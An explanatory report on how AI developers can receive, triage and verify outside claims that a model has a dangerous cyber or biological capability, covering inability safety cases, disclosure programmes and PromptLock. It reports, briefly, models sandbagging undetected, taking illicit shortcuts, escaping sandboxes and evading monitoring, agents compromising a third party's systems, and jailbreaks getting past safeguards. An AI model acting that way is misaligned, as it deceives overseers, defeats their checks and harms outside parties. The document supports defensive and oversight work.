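# Verifying Outside Claims That an AI Model Has an Unexpected Dangerous Capability

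## What an outside capability claim is and what it can overturn

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The company uses the results to form an assessment, which is a recorded judgement of what the model can do and whether the company may deploy it. People outside the company then use the model, and some report that it can do something the company had judged it could not. Such a report centres on a capability claim, a statement that a particular model, in a particular setup, can do a particular dangerous task. The person or organisation making the claim is the claimant.

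In November 2026, Gliha and Freeman (2026) published a report of roughly this kind, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. They wrote that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had bypassed the safeguards on four major AI platforms and generated plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The finding is about safeguards (the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop users from reaching a capability the model has), although the headline makes a claim about what AI can do.

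Each of the four developers has to ask whether the plans went beyond what its assessment recorded. If the assessment recorded that the model can write such a plan, and the developer relied on safeguards to keep it from users, the developer has to fix those safeguards. If the assessment recorded that the model could not write a workable plan, and these plans would work, the developer released the model based on a false conclusion.

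### How a developer gets to "this model cannot do X"

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and car making used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins recounts in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The most relevant part here is the inability argument, the argument that the model cannot do the dangerous task even with every safeguard switched off. Many developers have never published anything called a "safety case", but the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a developer makes this argument implicitly whenever it uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

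*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument in full to cyberattacks. It is meant as a proof of concept, but it is useful because it shows where the argument relies on each assumption.

Goemans and colleagues start from the conclusion they want, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it into risk models. A risk model names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In their worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. They count it as uplift only if the model raises the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to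 three years of professional experience. They advise developers to examine the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Nobody can run the test on a real power station, so the next step is to replace the attack with proxy tasks. These are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Experts or experiments with human participants establish what score an apprentice would get. Then the evaluators run the model on the tasks, often inside a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and a work plan). If the model, or a non-expert working with it, scores below the apprentice, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide the uplift.

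A low score may also mean that the testers did a poor job of getting the model to perform. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts or training, and it can change results dramatically. For example, evaluators may report pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, or pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@k can be far higher than pass@1.

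According to Goemans and colleagues, elicitation during testing is insufficient if it gets less out of the model than the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably get. The inability argument therefore includes a prediction that outsiders will not get much more from the model than the developer did. To check this prediction, the template has developers watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring always gives an imperfect picture, since some people have reasons to keep their improvements to themselves, and they recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a margin.

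Most serious outside claims challenge that prediction, but not all of them refute it. A claimant with a team of specialists and a month of custom training provides little direct evidence about what the data analyst with $1,000 could do. Once the specialists publish their scaffold, though, the analyst can download it. The AI Security Institute also holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, so a modest improvement by an outsider can overturn the argument for a model that scored just below it.

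Developers can't test in advance for kinds of attack nobody has seen before. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, with written protocols for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes a precedent from self-driving vehicles, the UL 4600 standard, which requires developers to systematically gather signs that safety claims have been violated. AI developers get some of these signs through unsystematic reports from outsiders.

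### Thresholds and the security terms in them

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Cybersecurity thresholds are worded using a few key terms. A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed software flaw, usually with a number in the CVE catalogue. Security researchers call it a one-day when some systems remain unpatched. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know about. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what it should not.

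The significance of many claims depends on whether the model exploits known flaws or discovers zero-days. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its member companies' thresholds as of January 2026, and nearly all treat the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. Amazon's threshold concerns a model helping a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities. OpenAI's "High" level covers, among other things, automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which could plausibly include old flaws on unpatched machines. A true report that a model exploits known vulnerabilities, such as the 2024 claim about GPT-4, might therefore bear on OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. Several companies also refer to "significant" or "material" uplift, terms that the Frontier Model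 Forum concedes have no agreed meaning.

The same document advises companies to base threshold decisions on several evaluations, since a single one is unlikely to settle the matter. A single outside result can still overturn the argument that a model is below a threshold, because the claimant has an easier job than the developer. The claimant only has to show that one necessary step in the argument fails, not that the model is above the threshold.

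### Which reports can defeat an inability argument

A defeater is a claim that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case, and it need not come from a test of the model. In 2026 a six-person outside team examined Google DeepMind's published case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). One step held that a model under ordinary oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, since a single faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems without any concealment. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" in DeepMind's case meant the bare language model or included scaffolds, tools and memory. Anyone checking an outside claim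 will face the same ambiguity, because the claimant's result often depends on a scaffold.

Outside reports tend to conflate four things: a new capability, a way around safeguards to an already documented capability, a tendency to misbehave, and an incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, contains an example of each.

| What the report is about | Example | Can it defeat an inability argument? |
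| --- | --- | --- |
| A new capability | In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser-engine flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days | Yes |
| A way past safeguards | In tests with prompts built to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% | Usually not |
| A tendency to misbehave | Given very hard tasks and a tempting illicit shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcut in 56% of tests; Astra never did | Usually not |
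| An incident | AI agents running a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems (the "Hugging Face incident") | Sometimes |

A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, does not usually refute an inability argument, because that argument does not rely on refusals. It undermines the argument that the model cannot do harm given its existing safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. The exception is when a developer has tested a model that refuses some of the test tasks and scored the refusals as failures. An outsider's jailbreak then reveals ability that the developer never measured. Developers often avoid this problem by testing a model before they apply any safety measures, but whoever checks a claim should find out whether they did.

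What a model tends to do is mostly separate from what it can do. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, so its low scores are no longer evidence of inability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could strategically underperform without being detected.

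After an incident, someone has to work backwards from the harm to determine how much the model contributed. A skilled person may have supplied the difficult part, or the attack may have required only capabilities the assessment had already recorded. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the main lesson is about missing safeguards. The Government Accountability Office's report also appears to be a finding about safeguards, at least until someone who understands grids or explosives has judged the plans.

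Even a valid defeater does more damage to some safety arguments than to others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the same DeepMind case, argues that many defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone but matter less where safety depends mostly on control measures.

### The two errors and who pays for them

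A developer can dismiss a true claim, or it can reopen an assessment for a false one.

If the developer dismisses a true claim, the model stays in use with weaker safeguards than the developer's own policy requires. The harm falls on whoever the model's users attack, such as a hospital with an unpatched server, and the victims have no say in the decision. The developer may later face emergency work and damage to its reputation. If the model is closed, the developer can at least withdraw access when it discovers the mistake.

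Reopening an assessment because of a false claim takes up the developer's staff time, computing and expert attention, which could have gone to a better report. If the company tightens safeguards while it investigates, users are affected too. The Astra case gives some idea of the disruption, although the finding there was correct. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers at first. It also warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A false claim that led to the same restrictions would deprive defenders of a useful tool without making anyone safer.

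The party that decides whether to reopen bears much of the burden of reopening, while strangers bear most of the harm if a claim is wrongly dismissed, which is a reason to be suspicious of quick dismissals. Goemans and colleagues list two related incentives among the defeaters in their template: developers have strong reasons not to pull a model from the market, and evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Claimants have interests too; a security vendor, for example, may be selling a product.

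Some false claims are partly the developer's fault. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential safety statements are often the ones outsiders can least reproduce. Companies publish the conclusion that a model is below a threshold but withhold the test protocol or their reasons for setting the threshold there. A claimant may then sincerely contradict that conclusion without knowing which attacker, budget and tasks it referred to.

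### Where inability arguments still carry weight

Developers already acknowledge that the strongest models of late 2026 have serious cyber capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and it rated Astra at Critical, the higher of the two levels in its published thresholds. It did so because it concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find zero-days and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A new report that Astra can write an exploit would not contradict that assessment. At least one outside evaluation was more cautious than OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Outside reports about Astra's hacking are most useful when they show a way past its safeguards.

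Inability claims now matter mostly in other domains, such as biology, and for models that are weaker, cheaper or open-weight (anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters). The 2026 dispute over whether small public models match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example.

Judgements about such models go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. In November Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude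 Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the new model performs about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. That is a lag of about five months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated a somewhat longer lag behind closed models, six to seven months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber index.

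Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. If an outsider shows that the inability argument for such a model is wrong, the developer cannot rely on a control argument instead.

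## Receiving a report and obtaining what it leaves out

A developer can't reconsider an inability argument until it hears about the finding that contradicts it, and often it doesn't. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts, including people who send and receive such reports. Many of the AI researchers they talked to did not know about existing reporting routes, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

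### How claims arrive

Developers officially take outside reports through vulnerability inboxes and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most of these focus on ordinary security problems, such as a bug that lets one customer into another's account. A report about what a model will produce may get no further than the inbox. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, sent xAI a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He emailed the company's address for problems with its models and included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the only reply was automated.

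Red-teamers whom a developer hires to attack its model at least have a contact inside the company. One such group is FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Adam Gleave. In its experience, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

Other claims come through a government and can include very little evidence, sometimes only a verbal description that the developer can't rerun. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found prompts that got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Claude Mythos 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government learned of the findings and on June 12, three days after the release, imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had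 no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Many claimants never contact the developer. They publish a preprint or post screenshots on X, so someone at the company has to search for their claims. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock, but searching preprint servers, code repositories and social media is a separate task. The inability argument in the template by Goemans and colleagues depends partly on that task, so a developer that uses such an argument should be able to name the person who does the search.

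### What the bounty programmes accept

OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026) and made its biology bounty a standing private programme in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also concentrates on biology, and Anthropic added a channel for cyber jailbreaks when it restored Fable 5. Google launched a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

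| Programme | What it accepts | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, account-integrity flaws; not jailbreaks | Public |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000; application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Model Safety | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000; application and non-disclosure agreement |
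| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5 | Unpaid; open to anyone, no non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in AI products; not jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues | Up to $20,000 |

None of these programmes clearly covers a report that demonstrates a dangerous capability but no broken safeguard. OpenAI's comes closest, since it considers other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A new capability usually has no such steps, because a developer can't remove an ability from a model the way it fixes a bug in a login page.

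Google (2023) excludes harmful uses of an AI product that are "already possible with other tools", such as finding a flaw in open-source software that a public code-analysis tool would also find. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* later repeated this exclusion. Read strictly, it doesn't cover a harmful use that no other tool makes possible, which is the kind of capability claim that matters most. But Google also excludes related findings such as jailbreaks, so a claimant would have to guess whether Google would accept such a report.

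The gap is worst for models whose safety rests on an inability argument. On a heavily safeguarded model, a surprising dangerous result will usually count as a safeguard failure too. For example, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so a claimant who gets it to find one can report a jailbreak. A developer that judged its model incapable had much less reason to build safeguards. Without safeguards to bypass, a claimant has nothing that a jailbreak programme would accept.

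O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a low-effort remedy. Developers could add a way to mark reports on the existing security form as being about a capability, publish rough thresholds for what is worth reporting, and have trained staff evaluate the reports. They doubted that a separate inbox would be best, since claimants often need a jailbreak to reach a capability and can't always tell whether they have found a jailbreak or a capability.

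### The standard flaw report

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems, borrowing from software security. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what goes into it:

- **System.** The product and model in which the flaw appeared.
- **Timestamps.** When it appeared.
- **Description.** What happened.
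- **Reproduction.** How someone else can make it happen again.
- **Policies violated.** Which of the developer's rules the behaviour breaks. This field fits capability claims badly, because the finding may break no rule. What it contradicts is the assessment, so the most useful entry is the sentence in the developer's published assessment that the claimant thinks is wrong.
- **Tags.** Labels that help the recipient decide what to fix first.
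- **Statistical validity.** How often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Longpre and Appel recommend this for any flaw in what a model outputs.

FLARE-AI, the 2026 successor, is a working web form with six required fields: who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The long version has about thirty fields. The optional ones include reproduction steps, statistics, evidence files and session identifiers, which let a developer find the matching conversation in its own records. Keeping the required part short was a deliberate compromise. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms discourage people from reporting, while the developers who receive reports wanted more detail. As a result, someone can fill in every required field without giving the developer anything it could rerun.

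### The minimum for a capability claim

Suppose a security start-up emails a developer to say that the developer's model found and exploited a zero-day in a popular web server, "fully autonomously", in 40 minutes. The email adds that the developer's published assessment rules out this capability, and it includes a short video. The claim may well be true, but the developer can't tell yet. The left column below lists the minimum information the developer needs, and the right column lists the questions to send back.

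| What the developer needs | What the email gives | Questions to send back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model identifier and date | A product name | Which exact version did you use, on which dates, with what settings, and through which service? |
| Full prompts and scaffold | Nothing | Can you send every prompt, including the system prompt, and the scaffold's code? Did the person who wrote them already know where the flaw was? |
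| Tools and internet access | "Fully autonomously" | What software could the model run? Could it search the web? When did a person step in? |
| Number of attempts, including failures | One success | How many runs did you start, on how many targets, and how did the others end? |
| Test of success | A video | What test did the exploit have to pass, and did you fix that test beforehand? How did you establish that the flaw was new? |
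| Complete logs | An edited recording | Can you send the unedited logs of this run and of the failures? |

A model's name identifies a system less precisely than people expect. Longpre and colleagues note that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people use through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Most of the forms in their survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

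The date matters because safeguards change while the model stays the same. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone who reruns the Amazon prompts today will probably see them fail, even if they worked in June.

The developer should ask for the success rate but should not reject a report because the rate is low. An attacker with a cheap model can run it a hundred times and keep the one success. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts the hijacking of an agent only if it works at least half the time, which may be a sensible threshold for a bounty but would be a bad one for capability claims.

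For a model that runs on the developer's servers, a session identifier may make up for missing logs if the developer still has the records. If the claimant ran an open-weight model on private hardware, the claimant's logs are the only record, so the developer should ask for them first, before someone deletes them.

The Amazon case shows how useful these details can be. Once Anthropic could examine the evidence, it gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, so the comparison is much easier to check than the verbal report was.

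A developer should also ask whether the claimant has published the finding or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for deciding what to handle first (the subject of the next section), but only two existing forms, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, include the question. The center is part of Carnegie Mellon University and has coordinated fixes between researchers and software companies since 1988.

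### Why claimants hold back

A claimant who leaves out the prompts may be hiding a weak result. There are also respectable reasons for leaving them out.

Legal risk is one reason a researcher may leave details out of a report. Testing a model for dangerous abilities often means asking for things that its usage policy prohibits, and Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may also ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". They recommend that developers offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules for testing. It would help if the commitment also covered account closures, since an automated filter can close a researcher's account halfway through an experiment even when the developer has promised not to sue.

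No company can waive the criminal law, though. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that might infer classified nuclear information, where whoever prompted it could face charges under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. In their second example, the only way to prove that a model can design a controlled substance might be to make the substance. A developer that receives such a claim should take legal advice before asking for further proof.

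Researchers also want to publish, and the biology bounties make that difficult. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its express consent, "even resolved ones", but keeps the right to publish their submissions itself. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, because attackers could use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these terms last indefinitely and don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Traditional software disclosure instead used an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still tell the affected parties. Anthropic's cyber channel is closer to that model. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.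 An agreed publication date is probably the most persuasive thing a developer can offer a claimant whose preprint is nearly finished.

Then there is the content itself. A careful claimant won't email a working exploit or a biological protocol to a general inbox, and the developer shouldn't want that either. Child-safety organisations have faced a harder version of this problem, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. They advised Longpre and colleagues to split such reports in two, with the evidence going to a specialist authority and a cleaned-up account going into the ordinary system. A developer could handle hazardous capability claims the same way. The intake team would get the model version, dates, number of attempts and a general description of the task, and only a specialist reviewer bound to confidentiality would see the outputs. (Papers raise the related question of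 how much to release to whom, which a later section takes up.)

Anonymity would reassure some claimants, but only three of the twelve systems in the survey allow it. The developer also can't ask an anonymous claimant questions if it has no way to reach them. Longpre and Appel suggest a reporting interface through which an anonymous claimant can keep talking to the developer while it reproduces the problem, which an ordinary email address doesn't allow.

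Developers also have a reason to hold back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that written records of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company worried about this may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because reports can also go unanswered when a safety team is overworked.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

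If a claimant doesn't trust the developer, or the finding affects several developers, it would help to have somebody else to tell. O'Brien and colleagues designed a system for this after interviewing 66 experts. It deals with dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. There are three roles:

1. A **finder** discovers the capability. This can be the developer, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
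2. A **coordinator**, preferably a US government office, receives the report, sorts it and passes it on if it is important enough.
3. **Defenders** check the claim and act on it. They include government agencies, AI companies and others such as DNA synthesis firms.

In one scenario, the outside claim comes from academic researchers who use a scaffold and fine-tuning (extra training) to get a biological design tool to produce plausible designs for viruses. They tell the company, which must then tell the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves. The coordinator alerts a working group led by the defence or health department, which verifies the result in a government laboratory. Agencies then ask the company for tighter access controls and work with DNA synthesis firms to improve their screening of orders.

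The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) breaks this down into $6 million for fifteen staff, $1.5 million for technology and $500,000 for outreach and training. Each report would therefore cost between $8,000 and $80,000, which covers sorting and compliance work. The defenders would pay for the laboratory test in the scenario from their own budgets.

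The volume estimate assumes that most reports come from five to ten leading companies that run evaluations roughly every quarter. If each company tested five capabilities each time, they would produce 100 to 200 reports a year, and the rest of the estimated range would cover whistleblowers and independent researchers. The estimate is probably too low for late 2026, because so many people can now download a strong open-weight model and test it themselves.

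O'Brien and colleagues also drafted a list of what a report should contain, which shows that they were thinking mainly of developers as the finders. It includes the model's identity, all the dangerous-capability evaluations run on it, the planned mitigations and the computing power used in training. They left out fine-tuning techniques, which they considered commercially sensitive. Omitting these from a report of an outside claim would be a mistake, because the claimant's fine-tuning may be what brought out the capability.

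### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built the system that O'Brien and colleagues described. It was meant to strengthen reporting under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Several partial substitutes exist.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has said it will take part. The clearinghouse's remit suggests it will deal more with software flaws, including those that AI finds, than with reports on what a model can do. The CERT Coordination Center is connecting FLARE-AI to its disclosure process, and according to Carnegie Mellon University it will be able to issue CVE numbers and alert all affected companies. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a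 few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Since the agreement is between companies, an independent claimant must first get one of them to listen.

American states have started to create channels for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. But someone who has shown in a laboratory that a model can do something dangerous usually has no incident to report. Kraprayoon and colleagues make this their main argument for a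 separate channel for reporting capabilities, which could give warning before anyone gets hurt.

### Objections to a central clearinghouse

A collection of reports about dangerous capabilities would be worth stealing. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but that only works for a service that does nothing more than forward them. A coordinator that sorts reports, asks questions and follows up has to keep records. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and recommend that the coordinator have very strong security and collect only the information it needs to sort reports.

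Companies also worry about leaks, and that sharing results with competitors could violate antitrust law. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that Congress or the Federal Trade Commission could grant an exemption for safety information.

A government that receives a report may also act before anyone has checked the claim. In the Fable 5 case, the order cut off all the model's users for more than two weeks over a technique that Anthropic says exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. Acting quickly would have been valuable if the report had been as serious as officials feared, but the case is a reason to have technical staff examine the evidence before anyone restricts a model, as the working groups would in the 2024 proposal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by giving this job to an independent body, which would grade jailbreaks against a common standard and notify developers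 and governments at the same time.

It is also unclear what people should report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions lead cautious companies to report everything and others very little. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI also warned about duplicate reports, since many people may submit slight variations on the same prompt.

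The most basic difficulty is that software security is only a partial guide. A coordinator there keeps a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it, but an AI capability may never be fixed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, early warning works only if malicious actors don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. They can already get an open-weight model, and they may learn what it can do as soon as someone else tries what the reporter tried. A coordinator could then do little except warn the people who run vulnerable servers or screen DNA orders, and it might not have long to do so.

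## Choosing which reports to investigate first

Safety teams that receive claims about dangerous capabilities already have more problems than they can examine. In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or trying to get around monitoring. Many of these incidents come from the companies' own tests, where even a low rate of misbehaviour adds up to a huge number over hundreds of thousands of runs. Most are not outside claims, but the people who can tell whether a model really did something dangerous would presumably have to check both.

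Open-source software projects ran into this problem earlier. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data over the internet, which used to pay people for reporting security flaws. According to LWN, curl ended the bounty in January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed it. In his slides, Stenberg estimates that these made up 30% to 70% of submissions, though he says the exact rate is hard to assess. Before that, he had required reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day.

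Rejecting every AI-assisted report would have been a mistake. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections. But even reports from a strong source need checking. In May 2026, curl's maintainers reviewed five findings from Anthropic's latest model and found one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

Stenberg could settle each report by reading his own code, but an AI developer often has to rerun an experiment on a model that behaves differently each time. The developer therefore has even more reason to sort reports before investigating them.

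### The first day's questions

A developer can sort most reports within a day, without rerunning anything, by asking five questions in roughly this order:

1. Is the report authentic?
2. Which model is it about?
3. Does the system card already record the ability?
4. Would the finding contradict an assumption in the assessment?
5. How bad would it be if true?

Here, a report is authentic if the events happened and the model did what the claimant says it did. *Report Credibility*, guidance from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it, because some extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a real one. Reasons for doubt include vagueness about the affected versions, a video with no written detail, an attempt to sell the recipient something, and a claim of catastrophe with no clear explanation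 of what would cause it. Poor grammar doesn't count, since many reporters are writing in a second language. CERT/CC also counts "mostly raw tool output" against a report, but developers want the raw logs for capability claims, so logs should count against a report only when it doesn't say what they are supposed to show.

The second question matters because news coverage often names the wrong system. The malware PromptLock, discussed below, used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* described the model as an open-weight version of ChatGPT. The difference is important because OpenAI can quickly change ChatGPT but can't recall copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded.

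Next, someone should check the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. Mills notes, for example, that Anthropic had already disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to break out of a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Those were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. A screenshot of such an attempt might look alarming without being news. It would be news if the task was an ordinary one, or if the rate was far higher.

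The fourth question is whether the report would change anything if it were true. If the claimant hasn't named the sentence in the assessment that the finding contradicts, whoever handles the report should look for it. For software flaws, CERT/CC uses the helpful test of asking what attackers gain that they didn't already have. An attack that requires full control of the victim's machine may be genuine and still give the attacker nothing new. Similarly, if an expert had to find the flaw before the model could write the exploit, the report may be accurate without weakening an inability argument about novices.

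The developer should answer the last question itself rather than rely on the claimant's label. According to LWN, Stenberg said that curl's reporters labelled every report critical because they hoped for a payout. But an inflated label doesn't make the finding false. CERT/CC advises analysts to judge the claims about a flaw's impact separately from whether the flaw exists, and to be more sceptical as those claims get more extreme.

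The order of these questions is flexible. CERT/CC says there is no need to judge the credibility of a report that would be out of scope even if true, so if the developer can answer the third question from the system card in two minutes, it should start there. If it can't establish authenticity within a day, it should move on to the other questions.

### PromptLock

On August 26, 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to the language model gpt-oss-20b, which wrote scripts on the spot to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

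ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis, and had not seen PromptLock used in an attack. In its press release the next day, ESET (2025) called the malware a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate, but said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept. Two details supported the view that it was a proof of concept. The function for destroying files was inactive, and the Bitcoin address in the prompt reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a criminal would be unlikely to use it to collect a ransom.

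PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET had known only that the uploader was in the United States. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned this two days after its announcement, but the correction on ESET's blog post (ESET, 2025) is dated September 3, eight days after the announcement.

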